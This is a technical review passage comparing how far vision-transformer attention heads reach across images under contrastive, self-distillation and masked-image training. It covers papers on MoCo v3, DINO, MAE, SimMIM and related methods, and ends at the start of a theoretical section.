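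The 118-pixel distance is slightly at odds with the view that the late heads follow objects in the middle of the picture. A head that spread its weight evenly over the central 10 by 10 patches would have a distance of about 102 pixels. To reach 118, the heads must put considerable weight further out, perhaps on off-centre objects, the edges of large objects or background patches that act as sinks. The 1.5-pixel difference from the uniform value is too small to interpret, since it could come from how the calculation treats the class token.

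KAMIM is a more convincing case of nearly uniform attention than MoCo v3. Its attention distance stays within about a fifth of a pixel of the uniform value in every layer, and its NMI never exceeds 0.0056. Heads with structured maps would be very unlikely to match the uniform distance so closely at every depth. In MoCo v3, both distance and NMI vary from layer to layer, so the match in the last layer is much weaker evidence.

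Entropy is a better measure for this question. For a homogeneous map, the KL divergence from uniform attention equals $\ln N - H$, where $\ln N$ is the maximum entropy and $H$ is the map's entropy.

Xie, Geng and colleagues found high entropy in most of MoCo v3's late heads, so these heads can't all be focusing on a few patches. But a head can have high entropy without attending to the whole image. One that attends evenly to the central 10 by 10 patches has 87% of the maximum entropy, although it ignores almost half of the image. A head whose attention map follows the shape of a large object could therefore also have high entropy.

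The strongest evidence against uniform attention comes from comparing attention maps with object outlines. For each head, Walmer and colleagues averaged the maps of all patch queries in an image, kept the area that held 60% of the attention, and measured its overlap with a hand-labelled mask of the object. MoCo v3's best heads matched the masks about as well as DINO's, which uniform maps couldn't do because they have no strongest area.

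These scores are for the best head in each layer, so they show only that some late heads are not uniform. A late layer could contain two heads that outline the object and ten that average over nearly the whole image. Reporting entropy and NMI for each head on the same images would show whether this happens.

### Local heads in MoCo v3's third layer

In one or two of MoCo v3's early layers, the average NMI is as high as SimMIM's or higher, so the model isn't homogeneous throughout. Park and colleagues traced this to unusual heads in the third layer, whose NMI is close to 1. They describe the layer as focusing on local areas, with attention that depends on the query.

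It isn't clear how many such heads there are. Their plot's caption refers to one outlier but the text refers to several, and the plot is a smoothed curve that doesn't show individual heads. The number affects how to read the average. If 11 heads have an NMI of 0.05 and one has an NMI of 1, the average is 0.13. If nine have an NMI of 0.05 and three have an NMI of 1, the average is 0.29. No head has the average NMI in either case.

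An NMI near 1 alone doesn't make a head local, but these heads are in a layer that also has short attention distances. This agrees with Walmer and colleagues, who found that attention distance dips around layers 3 to 6 of MoCo v3 and that offset local heads occur mostly in its first three to six layers. A small group of strongly local heads may account for much of that dip.

Park and colleagues found that the first layer pulls tokens into compact clusters, both within an image and across images, whereas most later layers spread the images apart. They suggest that the first layer acts as an extension of the initial patch embedding, but they don't test this. Claims about attention collapse in contrastive models should therefore specify that they apply to the later layers.

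### DINO: the same collapse without negative examples

DINO's loss, unlike MoCo v3's, contains no term that pushes different images apart. If $G$ is the pair of large crops of an image, $V$ the set of all its crops, and $P_t$ and $P_s$ the output distributions of the teacher and the student, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} = \sum_{g \in G} \; \sum_{v \in V,\, v \neq g} H\big(P_t(g), P_s(v)\big), \qquad H(a,b) = -\sum_k a_k \log b_k$$

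After each student update, the teacher's weights become $\lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$, where $\theta_t$ and $\theta_s$ are the teacher's and student's weights and $\lambda$ rises from 0.996 to 1 during training.

Park and colleagues include DINO in their attention measurements in an appendix, although they say that they do not discuss self-distillation. The appendix also includes a model similar to SimCLR, an earlier contrastive method. They describe this model as MoCo v3 with a momentum coefficient of 0, so the second network is a current copy of the first instead of a slow average. DINO, MoCo v3 and the SimCLR variant all had longer attention distances and lower NMI than SimMIM, BEiT and MAE.

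The collapse occurs without negative examples in DINO, without a slowly updated network in the SimCLR variant, and without small crops in MoCo v3, which uses only two large crops per image. None of these features is therefore necessary for the collapse. All three methods do, however, compute their loss from one vector per image and compare different views of the same image.

Comparing views may not be necessary either. In *UNIP*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025) examined attention maps to find out which pretrained models work best for segmenting infrared images. In DINO's ViT-S, they found local maps in layer 5, a mixture of nearby and foreground patches in layer 9, and nearly identical foreground maps for all queries in layer 12, with NMI approaching zero in the later layers. They report the same sequence in supervised models, which are trained to match each image to a label instead of another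 view.

Zhang and colleagues show maps averaged over all heads in a layer. Averaging could hide some dependence on the query, since different heads may vary in ways that cancel out. Their images are therefore stronger evidence of collapse in the layer as a whole than in each head.

DINO's heads also differ from one another, at least when the class token is the query. Caron and colleagues visualized the last layer of a ViT-S with 8-pixel patches on 480×480-pixel images. Different heads attended to different objects or parts, including partly hidden bushes and a small flag. This is consistent with a low NMI, because each head could still have the same map for every patch query. But the similarity between heads in MoCo v3 may not extend to DINO. Park and colleagues' appendix reports only distance and NMI for DINO, and neither measure compares heads.

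These maps are not uniform. Caron and colleagues turned the class token's attention into object masks, again keeping 60% of the attention, and compared them with labelled masks from PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday scenes. They measured overlap as the shared area divided by the combined area, using the best head of each model. For ViT-S/16, the overlap was 45.9% with DINO, 27.3% with a supervised model and 22.0% with a random baseline.

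The supervised model's low score fits the scattered patches that Walmer and colleagues found in its late layers. Supervised training and DINO can thus both produce late heads that largely ignore the query, though the patches these heads attend to differ greatly between the two. Walmer and colleagues suggest, while acknowledging that this is a guess, that supervised models no longer parse the scene in their late layers and instead prepare the final prediction.

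### iBOT and DINOv2: adding a loss for masked patches

The review *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) describes iBOT as DINO plus masked image modelling. iBOT keeps DINO's multiple crops, averaged teacher, and centring and sharpening of the teacher's output. DINOv2 scales up this approach to larger models and more data.

During iBOT's training, the student sees an image with some patches hidden, while the teacher sees all of it. For every hidden patch $i$, the student must match the distribution that the teacher produces at that position. *DecoDINO* (2025) gives the loss as

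$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{iBOT}} = -\sum_{i} p_{t,i} \log p_{s,i}$$

where $p_{t,i}$ and $p_{s,i}$ are the teacher's and student's outputs for patch $i$. In full, the loss for DINOv2 is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINOv2}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{iBOT}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KoLeo}}$$

according to Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*. The KoLeo term spreads the image vectors of a batch apart, so DINOv2, unlike DINO, does push different images away from each other.

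The masked-patch loss favors attention that depends on the query, because late heads that add the same vector to every token cannot help distinguish one masked patch from another. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, iBOT was similar to DINO in its early and middle layers, but its late layers collapsed less and had a higher NMI. They attribute this difference to the masked-patch loss.

The effect was only partial, since the NMI of iBOT's ViT-S still fell with depth and stayed below that of the MAE models. The comparison is fairly well controlled, because both methods pretrained plain ViTs on ImageNet and share most of their training procedure. However, iBOT both masks patches in the student's input and adds a loss on them, so the comparison doesn't show which of these changes keeps the late heads dependent on the query.

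Zhang and colleagues left out DINOv2 because it was trained on more data, and the other evidence on it is harder to use. Nozawa and colleagues trained a ViT-L/16 with registers on ImageNet-1k using DINOv2's loss and displayed the attention maps of the 16 heads in its last layer. Most of the maps were concentrated around the centre when averaged over ImageNet's validation set. The heads' maps also looked alike on a single example image.

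All of these maps are for the class token, which is a single query, so they can't show whether different patches have different maps. Averaging over a dataset can also make heads look more similar than they are, because heads that follow different parts of centred objects would all produce a blob in the middle.

The class token's attention in this family isn't uniform, though. Nozawa and colleagues averaged the maps of all 16 heads and marked every patch with above-average attention as part of the object. This method classified 80.7% of pixels correctly on a set of labelled ImageNet images, without any training for segmentation.

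*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) also reports that the registers of DINOv2 receive about 20% of the class token's attention from layer 6 onwards, and that the share in DINOv3 reaches 28.7% in layer 11. These models have four registers among 200 or more tokens, so uniform attention would give the registers at most about 2%.

The most relevant result for patch queries is in *Objects as Addresses*, which describes a DINOv2 head whose attention depends on which object the query patch belongs to. On a photograph of a single object, such a head could have an NMI close to zero and look collapsed.

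That head may be exceptional, and DINO might have similar ones. To test whether the masked-patch loss preserves query dependence in DINOv2, researchers would need to train the same model with and without that loss and measure the NMI of every late head, preferably on images with several objects. No such comparison seems to have been published.

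## Masked image modelling: heads that stay local, and exceptions

iBOT's masked-patch loss only partly stops late heads from ignoring the query. In models that train on masked patches alone, such as SimMIM, BEiT and MAE, late attention depends much more on the query, and many heads attend close to it. Calling these models "local" is still a simplification. They also have long-range heads in most layers, and their distances vary with the masking scheme and the design of the network. Two variants of masked modelling have even produced much longer distances than the methods they modify.

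### Why predicting hidden patches favours nearby ones

A mask token starts with no information about the image except its position, so the network must fill it in using visible patches. The nearest ones are usually the most useful because they tend to share the hidden patch's colour and texture. Even when MAE hides 75% of the patches at random, a hidden patch away from the border has at least one visible patch among its eight neighbours about 90% of the time, and the 5 by 5 block around it contains six visible patches on average.

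Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this a learning shortcut in *SemanticMIM*. Neighbouring patches have similar targets, and the position embedding on each mask token makes the patches beside it easy to find. The network can therefore do well by copying from nearby patches.

In *Understanding Masked Autoencoders From a Local Contrastive Perspective*, Yue, Bai and colleagues (2023) masked the same positions in every image and compared the mask tokens' attention maps in MAE's decoder between images. In the first decoder layer, the average cosine similarity was as high as 0.9, so the heads' attention there depended mostly on position and very little on content. The mask tokens attended mainly to the visible patches around them. In later layers, attention shifted towards nearby foreground objects.

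They then replaced the transformer decoder with simpler ones that could only use a small neighbourhood. A fixed weighted average over about 5 by 5 patches, followed by a small network, gave 82.5% accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning. A single convolution with a 5 by 5 window gave 82.9%, the same as the transformer decoder. MAE's decoder evidently doesn't need long-range attention to train a good encoder. These experiments don't show that the encoder also works locally, because it could still attend across the whole image. To test that, Yue and colleagues measured attention distances, which were clearly lower in MAE than in DINO or DeiT.

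### Short and long distances in the same layer

Xie and colleagues found that every layer of SimMIM's ViT-B mixes very local heads with global ones, so its low average attention distance does not come from heads that are all moderately local. This is consistent with Park and colleagues' report that the spread of normalized mutual information (NMI) among SimMIM's heads stays about the same at all depths, unlike the spread among MoCo v3's heads.

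Attention maps can make masked models look more uniformly local than they are. *Learning with Unmasked Tokens Drives Stronger Vision Learners* (Kim et al., 2023) shows maps from the last layer of the published MAE ViT-B/16 that highlight only patches near the query, whether the query lies on an object or in the background. But the maps cover only a few selected heads, so they don't show how many others attend further away. The paper also uses 480×480-pixel images, which have 900 patches instead of the 196 in MAE's training images, and this could change the maps.

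*Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) contradicts the results above. It reports attention distances of about 80 to 120 pixels for every head and layer of an MAE ViT-B, measured on 100 ImageNet images without masking. On another set of images, the distances exceeded 110 to 120 pixels. Uniform attention gives 116.5 pixels on a 224-pixel image, so by this measurement MAE has no strongly local heads.

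MAE's standard implementation could explain the discrepancy, because it shuffles the list of patches and then discards the end of the list. With a masking ratio of zero, it discards nothing but still shuffles, so the patches enter the encoder in random order. If a researcher computed distances as though the order were unchanged, the attention distance between different patches would average about 117 pixels, however close together the patches were. Only attention from a patch to itself would lower a head's average, and a head with a third of its attention there would average 78 pixels. This mistake would produce about the range reported, but whether it happened here is a guess. Walmer and colleagues, Park and colleagues and Yue and colleagues all found shorter distances in MAE than in models that compare views, so the 2026 result needs replication before it can count as strong evidence.

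### How masking ratio and patch size change the distance

Xie and colleagues compared SimMIM models trained with different masking ratios and sizes of masked square. They summarised each setting by its AvgDist, the average distance from a masked pixel to the nearest visible one. For a single masked square surrounded by visible pixels, AvgDist is about a sixth of the square's side, or 5 pixels for a 32-pixel square. It rises when adjacent squares are masked too. By a rough calculation, SimMIM's default of masking 60% of the image in 32-pixel squares gives an AvgDist of about 11 pixels.

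Fine-tuning accuracy was highest when AvgDist was between roughly 10 and 20 pixels, and attention distance was also small in that range. *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* (2026) restates the original SimMIM paper's explanation for the accuracy, which is that the network can copy visible pixels if they are too close, and the task becomes too hard if they are too far away. This doesn't directly explain the attention distances, since a network that copies adjacent pixels should need very local heads.

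The experiment used Swin-B, whose attention windows limit how far a head can reach in each layer. The windows cover more of the image in deeper layers, as the network merges patches. In the first layers, a standard window of 7 by 7 patches covers only 28 by 28 pixels. A plain ViT has no such limit, so its attention distances might respond differently to the same change in masking. The plot also gives only one average distance per model, so it can't show whether the change occurred in early or late layers. It also doesn't show that shorter attention distances caused the higher accuracy, because changing the masks altered the whole training task.

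Yue and colleagues ran a similar test on a plain ViT-B/16. They pretrained MAE for 100 epochs at each of five masking ratios, from 0.3 to 0.9. Attention distance increased with the ratio, and the effect was larger in the deeper layers.

These two results seem to conflict. By the same rough calculation, MAE's 16-pixel patches give an AvgDist of about 3 pixels at a masking ratio of 0.3, 9 pixels at 0.75 and 17 pixels at 0.9. Yue and colleagues' settings therefore extend from well below Xie and colleagues' best AvgDist range to its upper part. MAE's attention distance rose as the masking ratio increased across these settings, whereas SimMIM's was small within the best range.

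The windows in Swin-B may account for part of this. Another possible reason is that MAE's encoder never receives mask tokens. At a ratio of 0.9 it processes only about 20 scattered patches, so most heads have no close neighbours to attend to during training. SimMIM's encoder always has a full grid, although many of its tokens are placeholders. Separating these explanations would require training the same ViT with both methods over the same range of masks.

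Attention can also be local without masking. Yue and colleagues also trained ordinary autoencoders, which receive the whole image and reproduce it. When each token had to reproduce only its own 16-pixel patch, attention distance was much lower than in MAE, because each token already contains the patch it must reproduce and needs little information from other tokens. When each token had to reproduce a larger block centred on itself, attention distance increased, especially in the first two layers.

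The model trained to reproduce single patches had the shortest attention distances but reached only 78.7% accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 82.9% for MAE and 78.6% for a model with no pretraining. With blocks of 112 pixels, accuracy rose to 81.8%. Short attention distances alone therefore do not show that pretraining was useful.

### Predicting inside the encoder or in a separate decoder

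Because SimMIM and BEiT have no separate decoder, some of their late layers must act as one. Park and colleagues see signs of this in SimMIM. A linear classifier's accuracy rises through most of the network and falls near the end, and the last few layers also remove fine spatial detail from the features. MAE's later encoder layers keep that detail, except for the last one.

The two designs also differ in how strongly attention depends on the query, as measured by NMI. MAE has a lower NMI than SimMIM in the later encoder layers, but NMI is higher in MAE's decoder. Park and colleagues conclude that the decoder reconstructs patches from their neighbours. Part of SimMIM's strong query dependence in late layers may therefore come from preparing the pixel predictions, a task MAE leaves to its decoder.

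The decoder result is weaker than it looks, because Park and colleagues measured MAE with a masking ratio of zero. The decoder then receives an encoded version of every patch and no mask tokens, which never happens during training. A head that attended only to the query patch would have an NMI of 1 without using any neighbours. Yue and colleagues' maps are better evidence that heads use neighbours, since their decoder had masked patches to fill in.

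MAE has a separate decoder, but in Park and colleagues' wider comparison it still resembled SimMIM and BEiT more than the contrastive models. Even so, SimMIM's numbers aren't necessarily typical of all masked models, particularly for the last layers.

BEiT's relative position term also makes the designs harder to compare. Yuan and colleagues trained a BEiT ViT-B with absolute position embeddings and random masking instead of relative positions and block masking. Their model still attended more widely in lower layers and more locally in higher ones, the opposite of MoCo v3. BEiT's local heads therefore don't depend on relative positions or on masking patches in blocks.

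### MAE on ViT-Tiny, compared with random weights

*An Experimental Study on Exploring Strong Lightweight Vision Transformers* compares attention before and after training in a ViT-Tiny with 5.7 million parameters, 12 layers and 12 heads per layer. After 400 epochs of MAE pretraining on ImageNet-1k, the model had much lower attention distance and entropy than it did with random weights. SimMIM pretraining also produced local, concentrated attention in the higher layers, while DINO and MoCo v3 left attention there broad and global.

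In most layers of the MAE ViT-Tiny, the heads had a wide range of attention distances. In the last several layers, nearly all heads were local and the range was narrow. The published MAE ViT-B had more global and broader attention in its higher layers than this ViT-Tiny.

Model size is one possible reason. If so, Walmer and colleagues' finding that a method's profile hardly changes with size would not extend to models as small as ViT-Tiny, since their smallest MAE model was a ViT-B. But the ViT-Tiny model also had a decoder with only one transformer block, instead of MAE's usual eight, because that worked best for such a small encoder. If a weak decoder leaves more of the reconstruction to the encoder, the last encoder layers should become more like SimMIM's.

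A further experiment in the same study supports this explanation. The team trained the ViT-Tiny both to reconstruct hidden patches and to match the last-layer attention maps of the larger MAE model. With both tasks attached to the last layer, some heads there attended to very few distant patches and others to very few neighbours. The team attributes this to a conflict between the two tasks. Connecting the decoder to an earlier layer improved the attention patterns and raised accuracy on several tasks, so the decoder's position seems to affect attention in the late layers.

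Masked pretraining also seems to need few images. After fine-tuning, ViT-Tiny reached 78.0% accuracy whether MAE pretraining used all of ImageNet-1k or a tenth of it, and 77.9% with a hundredth, about 13,000 images. With MoCo v3, accuracy dropped from 76.8% to 76.2% over the same range. Yue and colleagues pretrained an MAE ViT-B on a single image, and it still reached 81.8% after fine-tuning, 3.2 points more than from random initial weights. They think this brief pretraining leads the network to restrict its attention, an effect that would not depend on the content of the images. This is plausible, and if so, masked models would need far less data than supervised ones to develop local heads. But neither study reports attention distances for its small-data models, so this explanation remains untested.

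### KAMIM: a patch-level loss with nearly uniform attention

Krishna and Subramanyam's KAMIM is an exception to the claim that predicting hidden patches keeps heads local. Its attention is nearly uniform in every layer, whereas SimMIM's attention becomes much more local by the last layer.

The change to SimMIM's training task is small. KAMIM first marks keypoints, which are mostly corners, with an algorithm that compares each pixel with a circle of 16 pixels around it. It then divides the image into squares of 8 by 8 pixels and calculates the density of keypoints in each one, $\Omega_{ij}$. The weight of a square in the loss is

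$$W_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\Omega_{ij}/T)}{\min_{i',j'} \exp(\Omega_{i'j'}/T)}$$

where the temperature $T$ is 0.25 in the main experiments. If the plainest square in an image contains no keypoints, a square in which 10% of the pixels are keypoints has a weight of 1.5, and one with 25% has a weight of 2.7. The loss is otherwise SimMIM's absolute pixel error on the hidden patches, with the same masks.

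It isn't obvious why this should make attention global. Corners and fine details are harder to predict from neighbouring patches than plain surfaces, so giving them more weight may reduce the benefit of copying from neighbours. But the network still has to predict the content of each hidden patch separately, and uniform attention gives all patches the same information.

A simpler possibility is that KAMIM's attention barely changed from its initial state, which would also have been nearly uniform in all 12 layers. The distances at initialisation would help to settle this, but Krishna and Subramanyam don't report them.

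Their other results suggest some caution about the training runs. Pretraining lasted only 100 epochs. Under linear probing, the SimMIM baseline scored 16.1% with ViT-B and 21.0% with the smaller ViT-S, which suggests that the larger model had not trained well. Both KAMIM and SimMIM also reconstructed images poorly, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a standard measure of image quality) of about 12, which corresponds to a typical error of a quarter of the full pixel range.

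KAMIM's linear-probing accuracy on ViT-B was 34.0%, twice the baseline, so it learned something useful. Uniform attention could contribute to this, since an average of the whole image may be enough for a simple classifier. But the gains on ViT-Tiny and ViT-S were under two points, and accuracy fell on Swin-B. The attention measurements cover only ViT-B, so they show that a patch-level loss doesn't guarantee local heads, but not that weighting keypoints reliably makes attention global.

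### SemanticMIM: no direct path from visible patches to masked ones

SemanticMIM changes the route that information takes through the network. In BEiT, a mask token can attend directly to a visible patch beside it. Yuan and colleagues blocked that path by adding a few proxy tokens, which have no position of their own. If $I$, $P$ and $M$ are the image, proxy and mask tokens, each layer $l$ has two steps:

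$$[I^{l+1}, P^{l+1}] = \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{SelfAttn}([I^{l}, P^{l}])\big)$$

$$M^{l+1} = \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{CrossAttn}(M^{l}, [P^{l+1}, M^{l}])\big)$$

The MLP is the small network that processes each token separately. In the first step, image and proxy tokens attend to one another. In the second, the mask tokens attend only to the proxies and to other mask tokens, so all their information about the visible image comes through the proxies (eight in the main model). After pretraining, the researchers discard the second step and keep an ordinary ViT with eight class tokens.

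The average attention distance of SemanticMIM is between those of BEiT and MoCo v3. Distances increase with depth, as in MoCo v3, but the heads in each layer remain diverse, as in BEiT. In the late layers, the attention maps cover most of the object that contains the query and change when the query moves to another object. The longer distances therefore don't come from homogeneous attention, which makes SemanticMIM a very different exception from KAMIM.

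Both models predict the same target and compute the loss patch by patch. The local heads in BEiT's late layers therefore seem to depend on easy access to neighbouring patches as well as on the loss. However, SemanticMIM used a masking ratio of 60% and the BEiT baseline 40%. A higher ratio lengthened attention in MAE, so it could explain some of the increase here. The extra tokens could also have changed the heads.

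The narrow passage through eight proxies is a more likely explanation for SemanticMIM's longer attention distances than the absence of mask tokens from its encoder. Each proxy has to summarise many patches, whereas MAE's encoder doesn't process mask tokens either and still has local heads in its late layers. The proxies' attention, averaged over 500 images, covered almost separate regions, so they still passed on coarse information about position. Training otherwise identical models with 2, 8 and 100 proxies and measuring their heads' attention distances would test this explanation. Yuan and colleagues varied the number of proxies but reported only the models' accuracy.

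Another way to make copying harder is to perturb the position embeddings. *AdPE* (2023) did this to MAE during pretraining, choosing perturbations that made reconstruction harder. The resulting first-layer attention maps, averaged over 1,024 images, covered much more of the image than plain MAE's. This is consistent with the idea that masked models use position to find neighbouring patches. The evidence is limited, though, because an average map from one layer doesn't show how far individual heads attend or what happens in later layers.

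### Predicting features instead of pixels

I-JEPA hides patches but predicts their learned features instead of their pixels or fixed codes. As *CascadeJEPA* (2026) describes it, a context encoder processes only the visible patches and produces the features $z_c$. A target encoder processes the whole image and produces the target features $z_t$ at the hidden positions. A small predictor $g$ receives $z_c$ together with mask tokens $m$ for those positions, and training minimises the squared error

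$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert g([z_c, m]) - z_t \rVert^2$$

Predicting the target encoder's features instead of pixels resembles MAE, but it could lead to different attention distances. A pixel target contains only what is in the hidden patch, while a feature target can also contain information from the rest of the image, because the target encoder's heads have already mixed the patches. Copying the nearest patch may therefore be less useful. If the target encoder's heads are local, however, its features will mostly describe small neighbourhoods, and the context encoder could do well with local heads too.

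The masks also differ. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) notes that MAE hides patches uniformly at random, while I-JEPA hides four contiguous rectangles. A patch in the middle of a hidden 6 by 6 block is three steps from the nearest visible patch. Changing the mask can have a large effect even when the target stays the same. *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* reports that hiding 75% of patches in blocks instead of at random lowered MAE's linear probing score by 9.6 points. Any difference in attention between I-JEPA and MAE could therefore come from the target, the masks or both.

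No full head distance profile for I-JEPA appears to have been published, even in 2026. The closest evidence is in *DMT-JEPA* (2024), which shows that attention maps from I-JEPA's target encoder cover both foreground and background without separating them. Such broad maps would be unusual for a model with mostly local late heads. But the paper proposes a competing method, shows only a few examples, and reports neither attention distances nor NMI for them.

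*Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* trained several ViT-S models with I-JEPA, each predicting features from a different layer of the target encoder, and compared their accuracy. Measuring how local each head is in those models would be a better test of whether predicting features from deeper layers makes attention more global, because the masks can stay the same in such a series while the target changes.

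## Why the training objective changes head locality

Global heads in late layers may arise because the loss depends on a single vector for the whole image, as it does in contrastive, supervised and self-distilled models. These heads are often attributed to contrastive training, but the contrast between images is probably not the cause. Taking the image vector from the class token may add to the effect in the last layer.

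### Negative examples

Vision transformers trained with MoCo v3, CLIP, supervised classification or DINO all have only global heads in their final layers. MoCo v3 and CLIP use negative examples, but supervised classification and DINO don't, so negative examples aren't necessary for the final heads to become global.

If contrast is defined broadly, as any need to give different images different outputs, it can't explain why head locality differs between these models, because they all share it. A classifier has to separate images of different classes, and DINO's centring helps to stop the network from giving every image the same output. Masked models also have to produce different outputs for different images, or their reconstructions would be wrong.

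### One vector per image

*Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues, 2026) notes that most pretraining methods apply their loss only to the class token. MAE applies it only to patches, while iBOT, DINOv2 and DINOv3 have a separate loss for each. The head distances match this difference in losses well. Models with only an image-level loss have only global heads in their late layers, while MAE, SimMIM and BEiT keep local heads there.

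A short calculation shows why the loss might matter. Suppose the image vector is the average of the patch tokens after the last attention step. If we ignore the small network that follows, a head's contribution to that average is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} A_{ij}v_j = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \bar{a}_j v_j, \qquad \bar{a}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{ij}$$

The loss depends on the attention maps only through $\bar{a}_j$, the average weight that patch $j$ receives. A head in which every patch attends only to itself and a head in which every patch attends uniformly both give $\bar{a}_j = 1/N$ for all patches. Their mean attention distances on the 14 by 14 grid are 0 and 116.5 pixels, but they contribute the same vector. An image-level loss therefore doesn't by itself require long attention distances.

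When the image vector is the average of the patch outputs, a loss on that vector requires long-range attention if some patches must have more weight than others. Suppose an object covers a quarter of the image and should supply 90% of a head's contribution to the vector. Even if the object's own patches attend only to the object, the background patches must give it an average of 87% of their attention, and many of them are far from it. With a separate loss for each patch, the average of the attention maps is not enough to determine the loss, because each query's map affects a different prediction.

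Hiding part of the input, which also distinguishes masked models from the others, seems unnecessary for local heads. Yue and colleagues' autoencoders saw the whole image and reproduced each patch, and they had even shorter attention distances than MAE. A patch-level loss doesn't guarantee local heads, since KAMIM has one and its attention is nearly uniform.

Models trained with both image-level and patch-level losses fall somewhere in between. Late attention depends more on the query in iBOT than in DINO, but average attention distance still rises in the late layers of the DINOv3 model that Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained. Perhaps the patch-level loss keeps attention maps different across queries while the image-level loss keeps them wide, though this explanation combines results from separate models.

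Su (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, proposes a related explanation called semantic diffusion, in which a network trained with an image-level loss spreads information about the whole image through its patch tokens, including patches whose content doesn't justify it. Su found that in deeper layers of a DINO ViT-S/16, the patch most similar to the class token was less often inside a labelled box around the foreground object.

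That result fits the hypothesis but doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because Su trained only DINO variants, all with the same image-level objective. It also concerns what the tokens contain rather than how far the heads attend.

### Reading the class token

Supervised models, CLIP, DINO and MoCo v3 normally compute their loss from the class token. In the last layer, the class token's output depends on its own attention map and on the values of all tokens, while the attention maps of the patch queries affect only the patch outputs, which are not used in the loss.

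Training can therefore change those maps only indirectly, through weights that patches share with the class token and through the vectors that arrive from earlier layers. The last layer's query matrix learns only from the class token's query. In one step of plain gradient descent on one image, the change to the matrix alters the query of patch $i$ by

$$\Delta q_i = \frac{x_{\mathrm{cls}} \cdot x_i}{x_{\mathrm{cls}} \cdot x_{\mathrm{cls}}}\,\Delta q_{\mathrm{cls}}$$

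where $x_{\mathrm{cls}}$ and $x_i$ are the normalised vectors from which the layer computes its queries. Patches that resemble the class token move with it, and patches that resemble one another move together. Many ViTs also add a learned constant to every query, and a change in that constant moves all queries equally.

This argument is inferred from the architecture rather than from experiments, but Marouani and colleagues provide a useful measurement. Just before attention, the cosine similarity between the class token and the patches was negative in DINOv2 and in DeiT-III, a later supervised version of DeiT, and close to zero in two modified versions of DINOv2. The similarity between patches stayed positive. Patch queries should therefore tend to resemble one another, but not necessarily the class token's query, which would make the patches' attention maps similar too.

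Token norms are also consistent with the argument. Raghu and colleagues studied a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet and compared the norm of each token's vector with the norm of the update that each layer added to it. In the second half of the network, the updates were relatively small for patch tokens and relatively large for the class token. The information that patch queries gather in late layers may therefore matter little to such a model.

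But the class token can't be the whole explanation, because the argument applies only to the last layer and global heads become dominant several layers earlier. In layer 11, the patch outputs become the inputs for layer 12, where the class token attends to them, so the loss does depend on the patch queries' attention maps in layer 11.

Raghu and colleagues also trained a ViT that averaged its final patch tokens rather than using a class token. In its later layers, tokens matched the input patches at their own positions less clearly than in the standard model. A classifier using only one of its final tokens was about as accurate as one using all of them pooled, whereas classifiers using single patch tokens from the standard model did poorly.

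Patch tokens therefore seem to become more alike, and more informative about the whole image, when the image-level loss is applied to them directly. A separate class token may even preserve local information in the patches. Raghu and colleagues compared the two models' tokens but not their attention distances, so the heads could follow a different pattern. Chen and colleagues have already trained MoCo v3 with and without its class token, and measuring attention distances in both versions would test the effect on heads more directly.

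### A theory with large and small areas

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers*, Huang, Wen and colleagues prove what a very small transformer learns from artificial images with a known structure under masked training and under contrastive training.

Each image has $P$ patches and belongs to one of $K$ clusters. A cluster divides the patches into areas, and all patches in area $j$ of cluster $k$ have the same content:

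$$X_p = z_j\, v_{k,j}$$

The vector $v_{k,j}$ is the feature of that area, and $z_j$ is its strength, which varies between images within fixed limits $L$ and $U$. All features have length one and are perpendicular to one another. Two patches may share an area in one cluster and belong to different areas in another.

Every cluster has one large area, with on the order of $P^{\kappa_c}$ patches, and smaller areas, each with on the order of $P^{\kappa_s}$ patches. The exponent $\kappa_c$ lies between 0.5005 and 1, and $\kappa_s$ between 0.001 and 0.5. Huang and colleagues call the feature of the large area global and the features of the smaller areas local. These terms refer to the number of patches, not to distance, and the patches in an area need not be contiguous.

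The transformer has one layer with one head. A single matrix $Q$ replaces the product of the query and key matrices, and the values are the patch contents themselves. $Q$ starts at zero, so attention starts out uniform. Each patch also has a fixed position vector $e_p$, perpendicular to the other position vectors and to all features. Two quantities then describe what the head has learned:

$$\Phi_{p \to v_{k,m}} = e_p^\top Q\, v_{k,m}, \qquad \Upsilon_{p \to q} = e_p^\top Q\, e_q$$

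The feature-position correlation, $\Phi_{p \to v_{k,m}}$, measures how strongly position $p$ attends to a feature wherever it appears. The position-position correlation, $\Upsilon_{p \to q}$, measures how strongly position $p$ attends to position $q$ regardless of what is there. Under the masked objective, a hidden patch $p$ has a position but no content, and its attention score for a visible patch $q$ in area $m$ is $z_m\Phi_{p \to v_{k,m}} + \Upsilon_{p \to q}$.

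In the masked objective, the head's output at each hidden patch must match that patch, and the loss is the squared error. In the contrastive objective, the model averages the outputs of all patches into one vector, without a class token. The vectors for two copies of an image with different patches hidden must match each other and differ from those of other images. Since both objectives hide patches at random, masking alone can't explain any difference in what the model learns from them.

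### The information gap

The imbalance between the areas enters the theory through a quantity called the information gap:

$$\Delta = (1-\kappa_s) - 2(1-\kappa_c)$$

Ignoring constant factors, $P^\Delta$ is the square of the large area's share of the image, divided by the share of a small area. On a grid of 196 patches, a large area of 140 and a small one of 14 give a gap $\Delta$ of about 0.37. If the large area has 28 patches instead, the gap is about −0.24, even though the large area is still twice the size of the small one. One area always dominates in this theory, and $\Delta$ measures whether it does so strongly enough to change the course of masked training.

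### Theorem 4.1: masked training

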